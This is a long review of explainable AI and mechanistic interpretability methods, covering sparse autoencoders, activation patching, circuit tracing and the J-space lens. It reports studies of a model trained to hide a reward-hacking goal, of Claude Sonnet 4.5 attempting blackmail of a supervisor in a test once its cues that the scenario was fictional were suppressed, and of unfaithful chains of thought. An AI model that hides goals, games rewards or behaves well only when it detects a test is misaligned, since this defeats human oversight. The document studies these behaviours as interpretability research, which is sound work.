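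The form of the explanation may be part of the problem. Afroogh and colleagues describe a review by Hoffman of 34 XAI systems from 2019 to 2021. Most of the systems only displayed information, such as which features were important. Few let users explore the system or adapt it interactively, although Hoffman considers interactive adaptation the most helpful way to make sense of a system. Developers also have trouble passing explanations on. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 of the 34 respondents (44.1 percent) found it difficult to explain the results to end users.

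### How failures add to the literature

Each of these failures has led to more papers. Researchers have criticized the random-weights test and proposed fixes. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two new versions, one that averages out noise and one that avoids biased measures of similarity. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a language model's activations as combinations of a few internal features. The automatic interpretability scores were often similar for trained and random language models, so Heap and colleagues recommend random models as a routine comparison.

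*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a way to train models so that different explanation methods agree more, and lets the developer choose how much. This would spare users a confusing choice, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. *The Attribution Impossibility* also offers a method alongside its proof. The method, DASH, uses an ensemble of models, and the paper presents it as an optimal compromise of its kind.

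Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 papers from about two years of three conferences. Most proposed new methods, and about 17 percent, or roughly 105, proposed a new way to evaluate explanations. Nobody has counted how many of these respond to a published failure, so the share of the field's growth that comes from criticism is unknown.

A contested test rarely removes a method from use, so failures add more to the field than they would if researchers dropped the methods that failed. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, and applies the random-weights test to it. In some settings, the maps before and after randomisation had a similarity of about 0.99, close to the result that counted against Guided BackProp in 2018. The paper cites Binder and colleagues' objections and treats the test as one complementary diagnostic, so the poor result does not rule the method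 out.

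## How mechanistic interpretability explains a network, and why it grew as a separate field

Feature attributions show how much each part of an input affected the output, but not what the network did in between. Mechanistic interpretability studies those internal steps. Researchers identify what the parts of a network represent, work out how the parts affect one another, and change some of them to see whether the output changes as expected. Chris Olah coined the name in 2020. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that he wanted to set this work apart from saliency maps, which many researchers had come to distrust. The failures of earlier explanation methods therefore helped start a new field.

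### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, with one for each neuron. An internal feature is a property that the network represents in these numbers, such as the text being in French. Some neurons come close to representing a single feature each, which would be the simplest arrangement. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give the example of a curve detector in an image network, which responds to pictures that contain a curve. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

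The usual explanation is superposition. A network has more features than neurons, so it represents each feature as a direction, a pattern of values across many neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features: French as (1, 0), law as (−0.5, 0.87) and cooking as (−0.5, −0.87). If a text has several of these features, the layer's activations are the sum of their patterns. To read one feature back, a later layer can multiply each activation by the matching number in that feature's pattern and add the results.

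| Text | Activations | Score for French | Score for law | Score for cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In French | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| In French, about law | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| In French, about law and cooking | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later layer ignores negative scores, it gets the first text right. It also finds both features of the second text, though at half strength. In the third text the patterns cancel out completely. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once, which is usually true, since most texts have nothing to do with cooking. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so they have room for far more directions than neurons, with little overlap between them. In the example, the first neuron's value changes with all three features, so no single name would describe it.

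*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists superposition as a hypothesis, along with the idea that features are directions. Much evidence supports both, but Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a 2024 study by Csordás and colleagues in which recurrent networks stored sequences in a way that does not fit the idea of features as directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds internal features

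A sparse autoencoder estimates these directions from examples. Researchers run the model on many texts and record its activations x at one layer. For each x, the autoencoder calculates a strength aᵢ for every feature, which is zero or positive, and rebuilds the activations from the features' directions dᵢ:

x̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

In its basic form (leaving out constant terms), training minimises

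‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

where every direction has length 1. The first part is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty on the strengths, and λ sets how much it counts. The number of features m is usually much larger than the number of neurons. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could mix thousands of features for every text, and the result would be no easier to read than the neurons.

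Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activations exactly by using the first two directions at strengths 3 and 4, a total of 7, or the third direction alone at strength 5. The penalty favours the third direction because 5 is less than 7. But if λ is 2, the best strength for that direction is 4 instead of 5, because an error of 1 plus a penalty of 8 is less than a penalty of 10. A larger λ makes the description simpler but less accurate.

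Researchers, or a language model they use, label each of the autoencoder's features by reading the texts on which it is strongest, and the label can be wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5" when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could find the mistake because they could test every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, but nobody can test a feature for, say, polite refusal that completely.

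Researchers can divide a network's activations into features in more than one way. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work by Leask and colleagues on this point and concludes that the features are underdetermined as mechanisms. Even a clearly labeled feature may be a convenient description rather than a unit the network uses.

### Circuits and activation patching

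A circuit shows how features or larger components work together. A well-known example uses induction heads, which are attention components that continue a repeated pattern. When the word "Aunt" reappears in a text that has mentioned Aunt Sally, one component has already marked "Sally" as the word that came after "Aunt". An induction head finds the word with that mark and raises the score for "Sally". Neither component could produce this prediction alone, so listing what each one responds to would not explain it.

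Researchers use activation patching to find out which parts of a model matter. The method compares three runs. In the clean run, the input might be "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the model correctly answers "Paris". In the corrupted run, "the Colosseum" replaces "the Eiffel Tower", and the model answers "Rome". In the patched run, the researchers keep the corrupted input but overwrite one part's activations with those from the clean run.

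They then compare the score for the right answer, "Paris", minus the score for the wrong one, "Rome". Suppose this difference is 3 on the clean run, −1 on the corrupted run and 2 after patching. The share of the effect that the patched part restores is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4

or 75 percent. The part evidently carries much of the information about which building the text mentions.

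These percentages need not add up to 100. If either of two parts is enough to produce "Paris", patching each one alone restores 100 percent, but if the model needs both, patching only one may restore nothing. Researchers therefore also patch in the other direction, by putting corrupted activations into the clean run, and test groups of parts together. That takes many runs on a large model, so Arthur Conmy and colleagues developed ACDC, a program that tries removing each connection in turn and keeps those whose removal changes the output.

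If patching part of a model restores an answer, the model doesn't necessarily store the fact there. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layers patching identified as important for a fact were often not the best ones to edit to change it. The patching results were still accurate about the effect of replacing those activations.

### Tracing one answer through a language model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

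They used the method from *Circuit Tracing*, which starts with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder is related to the sparse autoencoder, but it reproduces the output of a network's neurons instead of rewriting activations at one point, and each of its features can contribute to every later layer. Its loss also has one part for error and one for sparsity, but the sparsity penalty levels off for strong features. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

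For a given prompt, researchers then draw an attribution graph. Its points include the active features and the words of the prompt, and its arrows show how much each point adds to later ones. A feature with a strength of 2 and a connection of 0.5 to a later feature contributes 1 to it. A graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so a program removes those with little influence on the answer. By default, this leaves about a tenth of the points and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. Researchers then group similar features by hand under labels such as "Texas".

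In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for saying the name of a capital to promote "Austin". A direct connection from Dallas to "Austin" operates alongside this two-step route.

The graph describes the transcoder, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they then suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that an internal representation of the state affects the answer. SHAP could have scored the words "Dallas" and "capital" but could not have found this step, because "Texas" does not appear in the prompt.

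The same method showed the model planning rhymes in advance. Before it began the second line of a couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and suppressing the "rabbit" feature made it write a line that ended in "habit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In another case, the model worked backwards from a suggested answer and wrote a calculation to fit it, which is one way a chain of thought can be unfaithful.

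### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave what they judged to be satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes capture only a small part of what the model does. They chose the published examples because the method worked on them, so the examples prove that such mechanisms exist but don't show how common they are.

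Part of the shortfall is reconstruction error, the difference between the transcoder's output and the network's. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the normalised error was 21.7 percent. Ameisen and colleagues also replaced the neurons of a smaller, 18-layer model entirely with features, and the most likely next word then matched the original's in only half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, researchers add the missing amounts back as "error nodes", which make the outputs match exactly but have no interpretation. In one graph, for a request, disguised by odd spelling, for malicious software, error nodes made up almost everything at the disguised words, and nobody could trace where the model's refusal came from.

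The graphs also treat attention as fixed, so they show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. When asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answered "B". The graph showed that the model had picked up the letter B from the prompt, but not how it had identified 1945 as correct. Induction heads present the same problem, so the new method explains less about the Aunt Sally example than older methods did.

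Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. Larger transcoders had lower error but even narrower features. Sometimes a specific feature replaces a general one in some cases, so the general feature represents something like "U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles". Grouping features by hand hides these gaps, but the groups then depend on the researcher's judgement.

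A more serious objection is that the transcoder may reach the right output by the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested one on a small logical model whose real steps were known. The transcoder could replace a long chain of steps with several short ones that gave the same result, and the sparsity penalty could reward this. The paper has only preliminary evidence for real language models. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar with a prompt about Copenhagen, where seven steps in another kind of graph collapsed into first-layer features in their own. The direct connection from Dallas to "Austin" might therefore be partly an artefact. The evidence for the Texas step is stronger, because swapping it with California changed the original model's answer.

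### Simpler methods and rival circuits

Sparse autoencoders did badly in several comparisons in 2025. In January, Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published AxBench, which tests how well internal features can be used to detect a concept in a text and to steer a model towards a concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model best. A simple method detected concepts better than the autoencoders did. It subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, and uses the difference as the concept's direction.

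In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result for detecting harmful requests. The team compared classifiers built on autoencoder features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. The probe did better, including on kinds of request that were not in its training data. The team concluded that it should put less effort into sparse autoencoders.

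Both comparisons concern concepts that researchers had already named and could illustrate with labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder doesn't use labels, which puts it at a disadvantage in them, but it can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for. Kenny Peng and colleagues defended it on these grounds later in 2025. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov replied more directly to the steering result. They found that many features respond to a concept in the input but have little effect on the output. When they selected features by their effect on the output, steering improved enough to compete with methods that use labels. These replies support a narrower claim than the original one, which was that sparse autoencoders would reveal the network's own units.

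Circuits have a comparable weakness. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed that several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour can pass the usual tests. They trained small networks on logical functions and searched exhaustively for circuits and algorithms that fitted. For example, two different algorithms can determine whether exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and rules out the case where both are. The other checks separately for A without B and for B without A. They found networks in which more than one such algorithm also matched the internal activations. They also found different circuits that reproduced the same behaviour.

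Larger networks cannot be searched exhaustively, so a researcher who finds one circuit that fits usually cannot know how many others would. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the model. Researchers who want to know which algorithm the network really uses need stricter tests.

### Judging the methods by their use

Many researchers have adopted the practical standard. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and others at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving up complete reverse engineering as their main goal in favour of working on problems where they could measure progress. Barez and colleagues call this approach "pragmatic" and contrast it with "ambitious" interpretability, which still aims at a complete account. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most of the field's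 successes come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and cites Orgad and colleagues' argument that few findings have so far improved any system's performance.

In one attempt at practical use, Lindsey and colleagues studied a model with a secret goal. Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained it to exploit known biases in a reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this when asked. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one of 100 when they removed the conversation format. One bias favoured adding a verse about the poem after the poem itself. Suppressing the related features cut the probability that the model would begin such a verse from about 48 percent to about 12 percent. However, Lindsey and colleagues already knew the secret goal, and a goal that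 nobody has described in advance is harder to find.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked instead for whatever concepts a model is ready to put into words. An older tool, the logit lens, takes the activations h from a middle layer and multiplies them by the matrix that the network normally uses at the end to score possible next words:

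scores = W_out · h

This shows which words the model would favour if it stopped at that layer, but it assumes that middle layers represent words in the same way as the last one. The new tool, the Jacobian lens, drops this assumption. It is named after the Jacobian, a table of gradients. According to thezvi's *No Space Like J-Space*, the lens measures how small changes at each layer affect the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. This gives every word a direction at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues call combinations of a few such directions the "J-space". It typically holds about 25 concepts at a time, although the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene commented that many overlap and perhaps six are distinct.

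The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes the main experiments. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, the model's answer about the number of legs changed from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, which suggests that the model uses one representation for several tasks. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and answered simple factual questions, but it could no longer rhyme, summarise or reason through several steps.

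The Decoder also reports on a safety test that placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it had a chance to blackmail a supervisor. Before the model wrote anything, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space. When the researchers suppressed these words, the model attempted blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour in the test therefore depended partly on signs that the situation was invented, and its answers alone would not have shown this.

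The swaps make this better evidence than labels alone, because they change the model's output in the predicted way. But the lens only finds concepts that correspond to words in the model's vocabulary, and thezvi notes that some automatic tasks leave nothing in the J-space. Failing to find a concept therefore doesn't prove that it played no part. The main results also come from Anthropic, which makes the model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic researchers find Claude has a hidden ‘thinking’ workspace* reports that the company released code and a demonstration, so outsiders can check the method on other models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

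### Why the field grew

Much of the demand came from concern about the safety of language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many newcomers came from outside language processing, or outside machine learning altogether, drawn by arguments that language models could threaten humanity's existence and that understanding them would reduce the danger. The blackmail test shows why people with this concern would want to see inside a model. If a model behaves well only when there are signs of a test, more tests of its behaviour may not reveal the problem. Barez and colleagues share the concern but say it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to help.

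AI companies had the models, computing power and staff for this research. Olah and other researchers at OpenAI wrote his first series of articles on circuits, which covered image networks and ran from March 2020 to April 2021. Some of them then moved to Anthropic and began studying language models in 2021. Anthropic's results often influenced what other researchers studied. After its researchers published promising work on sparse autoencoders in 2023, at least ten follow-up papers appeared by the autumn of 2024, according to a list by Saphra and Wiegreffe.

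Money and training made it easier to join the field. MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, has been an important way in since 2021. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available, had given millions of dollars in grants by 2024. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that students at elite universities could discuss the subject over free pizza. They do not estimate how many papers this support produced.

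Free tools also appeared. According to its PyPI page, the *circuit-tracer* package calculates attribution graphs for models that already have transcoders, displays them in a browser and lets users change features to test a graph. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring internal features, presents work in which researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode repeated and extended the tracing studies. These tools have not made tracing as quick as SHAP made feature attribution. A pruned graph often has hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows, and according to Ameisen and colleagues it takes considerable time and effort to understand. A geologist who wants one chart for a paper therefore has little reason to use these tools.

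### What the counts miss

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found few papers on mechanistic interpretability in Web of Science. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), Khanbayov and Kurban used software to assign topics to 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. They found mechanistic interpretability at three of the five.

| Year | Papers in Web of Science | Papers at the conferences |
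|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 | not reported |
| 2023 | 9 | 13 |
| 2024 | 23 | 27 |
| 2025 | not reported | 100 |

The counts of 23 and 100 differ mainly because they cover different years. The two sources give nearly the same count for 2024, and the conference count then rose 3.7-fold in 2025. The total number of papers at the five conferences also grew, from 14,399 to 19,800, so the topic's share rose about 2.7-fold, from 0.19 to 0.51 percent.

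Both counts are probably too low. Khanbayov and Kurban took their topics from titles and authors' keywords, so a paper on sparse autoencoders might have been missed. They found only 40 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2023 and 2024, while Moshkovitz and colleagues' figures imply about 117 at six meetings of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR from 2023 to early 2025. The larger total includes ICLR 2025, where the subject was especially common, but it probably also reflects a broader definition.

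Neither count includes work outside journals and conferences. Until mid-2023, most research on mechanistic interpretability appeared on blogs and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, or circulated in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the community argued against publishing because they feared that the findings would help others build dangerous systems. Anthropic still publishes major studies on its own website, including the work on Dallas and the J-space. Part of the rise since 2023 therefore reflects researchers moving to venues that databases cover, and may not be new activity.

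Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that mechanistic interpretability could reach 300 to 500 conference papers a year by 2027. It met their four criteria for topics likely to surge, which include recent rapid growth. But when they applied the criteria to data up to 2022, only 19 of the 71 topics selected went on to at least triple, so the forecast is far from certain.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

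A count also depends on what researchers mean by the word. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses:

- In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it finds causes inside the network, at the level of its intermediate representations.
- In the broad technical sense, any study of a model's internals counts, including its weights and activations.
- In the narrow cultural sense, the word refers to work by the community that grew up around Olah's articles and AI safety.
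- In the broad cultural sense, it covers all research on interpretability, especially of language models.

The four uses classify the same work differently:

| Work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching study by language-processing researchers | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Probe without interventions, posted on a safety forum | no | yes | yes | yes |
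| Kernel SHAP scores for a language model | no | no | no | yes |

Some researchers want an even stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would not meet it, because they explain only one stage of a prediction. Nanda, by contrast, avoided a strict definition in his popular 2022 guide and wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not ROME, a fact-editing method that uses activation patching.

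Nanda had credited patching to the ROME paper of 2022, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had both applied it to neural networks in 2020. Researchers in language processing have made many similar complaints. They had studied the insides of language models since at least 2016 and held their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018. They had trained probes, analysed attention and single neurons, and argued about whether a correlation shows that a model uses information. When newcomers presented similar methods as discoveries, some of these researchers objected publicly that the newcomers were reinventing probing or ignoring five years of literature. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often began their history of language model research in 2021 or 2022, so new readers might never have heard of the earlier work.

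The criticism is fair for probing and patching, and Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders to 1990s research on sparse coding. It is less fair for induction heads, because the new community explained how pairs of attention components work together, while earlier studies had mostly described single components. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, defenders of the newer work also argued that its detailed mechanisms gave deeper insight. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with the subject's new popularity, although they aren't neutral observers, since Wiegreffe took part in the earlier dispute over attention.

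The two groups were separate partly because they published in different places. Language-processing researchers did not read the forums, and the newcomers seldom submitted to the older community's conferences. The groups have since moved closer. The newcomers began to publish at machine-learning conferences, and workshops now invite speakers from both sides. Many language-processing researchers have also adopted the word "mechanistic", which attracts students and funders. The recent counts may therefore include papers that researchers would have written anyway under another name.

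## How reviews decide which work belongs to the field

The number of papers on mechanistic interpretability depends on what a researcher means by "mechanistic", and the same is true of explainable AI as a whole. Reviewers must first decide which papers to include, and their rules differ so much that some of their conclusions hold only for the papers they included.

### Which papers get in

Jacovi has the most inclusive rule, which admits any article about developing, implementing or using explanations or interpretations in AI systems. An article can qualify without calling its method an explanation or its system AI, as long as other people treat them that way. The rule may still leave out obscure work in other fields, because a paper cannot qualify this way until someone has noticed it.

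Nauta and colleagues require original work that introduces, applies or evaluates a method for explaining a machine-learning model. They define an explanation as a presentation of aspects of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms people can understand. "Functioning" includes a model's internal workings, and the definition also covers models that are simple by design. It leaves out related subjects such as fairness, safety and privacy. Nauta and colleagues treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms to avoid excluding work over terminology, but their title search still excluded some. The papers that introduced integrated gradients and the random-weights test appeared at two of the twelve conferences they searched, ICML in 2017 and NeurIPS in 2018, but neither title contains a word that begins with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret".

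Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define XAI as broadly as Jacovi does. They include mechanistic interpretability and class it as post hoc and model-specific. Yet in their summary of terms, they describe explainable AI as post hoc explanation and list transparent models separately, under "interpretable AI". Moshkovitz and colleagues count only post hoc methods as XAI. Afroogh and colleagues consider only post hoc explanations meant to build users' trust.

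The table compares the five reviews. "Implied" means the reviewers have no specific rule for that kind of work and the answer follows from their general definition.

| Review | Interpretable models | Mechanistic interpretability | Training-data attribution | Chain of thought | Papers that never call themselves XAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacovi | yes | yes (implied) | yes (implied) | yes (implied) | yes |
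| Nauta and colleagues | yes | yes (implied) | yes, under "prototypes" | yes (implied) | only with a search word in the title |
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | yes | yes, as post hoc | yes (implied) | yes (implied) | yes, but their searches miss them |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | no | yes | yes (implied) | unclear | only with a search word in the abstract |
| Afroogh and colleagues | no | no | no (implied) | yes | the purpose matters, not the label |

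Moshkovitz and colleagues treat chain of thought as an unclear case because a model writes it before the answer, whereas a separate procedure produces a post hoc explanation afterwards. Afroogh and colleagues include chain of thought among the kinds of explanation they think have failed. Their definition of XAI requires either a second, approximate model or scores for variables, so it excludes lists of influential training examples.

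Whether a review covers a model can also depend on how the model is used. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) excludes interpretable models that make the predictions themselves, but keeps decision trees and rules that imitate a black box. It therefore excludes a tree used to decide who gets a loan but includes an identical tree fitted to another model's loan decisions. The reviewers' search terms nevertheless included "interpretable ML algorithms".

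Other reviewers select by audience. Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective*, began with 1,707 articles and kept 58, all of them empirical studies of end users. This excluded even influential papers that only introduced an algorithm. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles on user studies and looked beyond AI. They argue that other reviewers have overlooked explanations in older systems, such as conventional search engines and phishing warnings. None of the five reviews in the table would count a phishing warning that involves no AI.

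### The standard taxonomy

Reviewers usually sort methods by stage (built into the model or post hoc), scope (local or global), access (whether the method needs the model's internals) and the form of the output. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka treat the first two as the main distinctions. They distinguish methods by access only when they are post hoc, because a model that people can understand doesn't need a separate tool to explain it.

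| Method | Stage | Scope | Access | Form of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | post hoc | local | inputs and outputs | feature scores |
| Grad-CAM | post hoc | local | internals | heatmap |
| Surrogate tree for a whole model | post hoc | global | inputs and outputs | decision tree |
| Rule list from CORELS | part of the model | global | does not apply | rules |
| Attention weights | disputed | local | internals | heatmap |
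| Sparse autoencoder | post hoc | local and global | internals | labelled internal features |

Nauta and colleagues use a more detailed scheme with six dimensions, including the type of data and the model's task, and a paper can belong to several categories in each. They distinguish 14 forms of explanation because the right way to evaluate an explanation often depends on its form. Counterfactual explanations answer a different question from feature scores, but they have no category of their own because they can be given as text, rules, images or other forms on the list. Anyone using this scheme to count papers on counterfactuals would have to search every category.

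The first four methods in the table fit the standard taxonomy well. Attention weights don't, because a network computes them as part of every prediction but remains a black box. Nauta and colleagues list attention mechanisms under built-in interpretability, together with models that people can read directly. They also list attention maps as heatmaps, alongside the output of layer-wise relevance propagation, a post hoc method. Afroogh and colleagues put attention visualisation in a third group, for techniques tailored to one type of network.

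The choice affects whether anyone tests the explanation. For a self-explaining model, Nauta and colleagues write e = f, meaning that the explanation method e and the model f are the same, so the explanation is faithful by construction. This holds for a rule list, because following the rules produces the prediction, but not for an attention heatmap, which leaves out everything the network did before and after it applied the weights. A researcher who assumed that built-in explanations are always faithful would skip the tests that Jain and Wallace ran in 2019.

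Sparse autoencoders are hard to classify by scope and access. They are clearly post hoc, because researchers train them on a finished model. The full set of features an autoencoder finds describes a whole layer over many texts, which is a global explanation, but the few features active for one text form a local one. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka sort mechanistic methods, they use "scope" to mean the part of the network under study, such as a neuron, a layer or a circuit, rather than whether an explanation covers one prediction or the whole model.

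"Model-specific" is also a poor description of a sparse autoencoder, because the term implies both that a method needs the model's internals and that it works on only one type of model. A sparse autoencoder needs activations, but researchers can train one on an image network as well as on a language model. Gradient methods also need the model's internals but work on more than one type of model. Classifying methods separately by the access they need and the models they work on would describe both more accurately.

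### "Explainable" and "interpretable"

Many reviewers draw the boundary with the word "explainability" or "interpretability", although researchers don't agree on what either means. Dhaini and colleagues asked 15 people, ten from industry and five from universities, to define both. Ten said that explainability concerns a model's outputs and decisions, and ten said that interpretability concerns the model itself, including its internals. Seven thought the words were interchangeable, including at least two of those who tied explainability to outputs. The practitioners used the terms more consistently than the academics.

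Like most of the interviewees, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka use "explainability" for why a system gave an output and "interpretability" for how the system works inside. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) divides the field by stage instead, using "interpretability" for models that are transparent by design and "explainability" for post hoc methods. Haque and colleagues define interpretability as an explanation of how or why a model made a particular prediction, which is close to what most of the interviewees called explainability. Zhang and colleagues note that authors often use the two terms, along with "transparency" and "understandability", as synonyms.

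These conventions can give the same work opposite labels. Activation patching examines a model's internals, so most of the interviewees would call it interpretability research. But researchers run it on a finished model, so it would count as explainability under the meta-survey's division. The name "mechanistic interpretability" follows the first convention. A reviewer who searched for "interpretability" to find models that are simple by design would therefore collect many papers on opaque networks.

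### How a boundary changes a percentage

The main results of the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues exclude the nine respondents who had used only interpretable models, but include another nine who had combined such models with post hoc methods. This boundary is sensible because the main questions were about choosing and checking post hoc methods.

None of the nine excluded respondents had used feature attribution, so adding them back lowers the share who had used it from 70.6 to 55.8 percent. If none of them had trouble checking the quality of an explanation either, the share with that difficulty would fall from 44.1 to 34.9 percent. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that people who use interpretable models don't have to verify that a separate explanation matches the model. The 44.1 percent figure fairly describes people who use post hoc methods, but it probably overstates how common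 the difficulty is among everyone who tries to make models understandable.

### The argument that XAI has failed

The choice of which work to include matters even more for Afroogh and colleagues' conclusion that XAI is paradoxical and that further attempts to reform it might add to the confusion. They exclude interpretable models and the use of explanations for debugging, and they give reasons for both decisions.

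They take the focus on users from DARPA's programme, which they read as making users' trust the main objective. On that reading, a developer who uses SHAP to find a fault in a model has gained only a secondary benefit of XAI. They leave out interpretable models because such models provide their own explanations. They also think the word "explanation" misleads people outside computer science. A doctor who sees that a model relied on a patient's age may infer that age causes the disease, although the explanation describes only the model.

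Their discussion of suppressor variables, which help a model without being related to the outcome, illustrates this last concern. Suppose a lender has two measurements, x₁ = r + a and x₂ = a, where r is the applicant's risk of default and a is an effect of age that has nothing to do with risk. The best model subtracts one from the other:

f(x) = x₁ − x₂ = r

Interventional SHAP gives x₂ a score of −(a − ā), where ā is the average of a, although x₂ by itself contains no information about default. Afroogh and colleagues consider such scores misleading. The score correctly describes the model, because raising x₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1. It is wrong only if someone reads it as a claim about who defaults. Afroogh and colleagues accept that XAI normally explains the model, but reply that its promoters offer it to doctors, managers and regulators who have to make decisions about the world.

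Under this proposal, the excluded work would continue under the name "Model-Centered Interpretability", which covers decision trees, attention visualisation and activation patching, as well as LIME and SHAP when developers use them to analyse models. The same SHAP chart would therefore count as Model-Centered Interpretability when a developer uses it to analyse a model, but as explainable AI when a lender includes it in a letter to a loan applicant.

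In their formal argument about XAI, a second model M₂ explains a black box M₁. If M₂ is incomplete or unfaithful, its relation to M₁ is unclear, so a third model has to explain that relation. The same problem arises for the third model, so the explanation is never finished. If M₂ is complete and faithful, M₁ was interpretable all along and M₂ was unnecessary.

### Objections to the verdict

DARPA's programme doesn't support this boundary, because it also funded interpretable models and gave extra credit for finding and correcting a system's errors.

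The boundary also excludes successes from the field. In Afroogh and colleagues' definition of XAI, the second model "is either unfaithful, or its faithfulness is unknown". Their definition of interpretable AI includes models that become transparent only through later research. They would therefore classify a large network as interpretable AI if someone fully explained it, so a complete explanation could never count as a success for XAI. They also discount debugging, reporting that XAI has mostly helped developers but listing this among the symptoms of failure because developers were not its main audience. A reviewer who counted developers as users would call this an achievement.

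The formal argument treats faithfulness as all or nothing, but a surrogate can be partly faithful. If its predictions are within two points of the black box's on 95 of 100 loan applications, a lender can find this out by running both models, without a third model to explain how they relate. A complete explanation can also be useful. For example, source code reconstructed from a compiled program does exactly what that program does, but in a form people can read.

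Some of the evidence about users is also weaker than it looks. Afroogh and colleagues cite a 2023 trial of 457 clinicians by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, in which a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. Without explanations, the biased AI lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. The explanations did not cause the fall, but they did not reliably reduce it either, since the difference was not statistically significant.

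Afroogh and colleagues have better support for their narrower claim that showing people a post hoc explanation of a black box does not reliably help them judge the model's advice. Bansal and Vaccaro's results also suggest this. But we can infer little from this claim about whether explanations help developers find faults, and nothing about whether interpretable models work.

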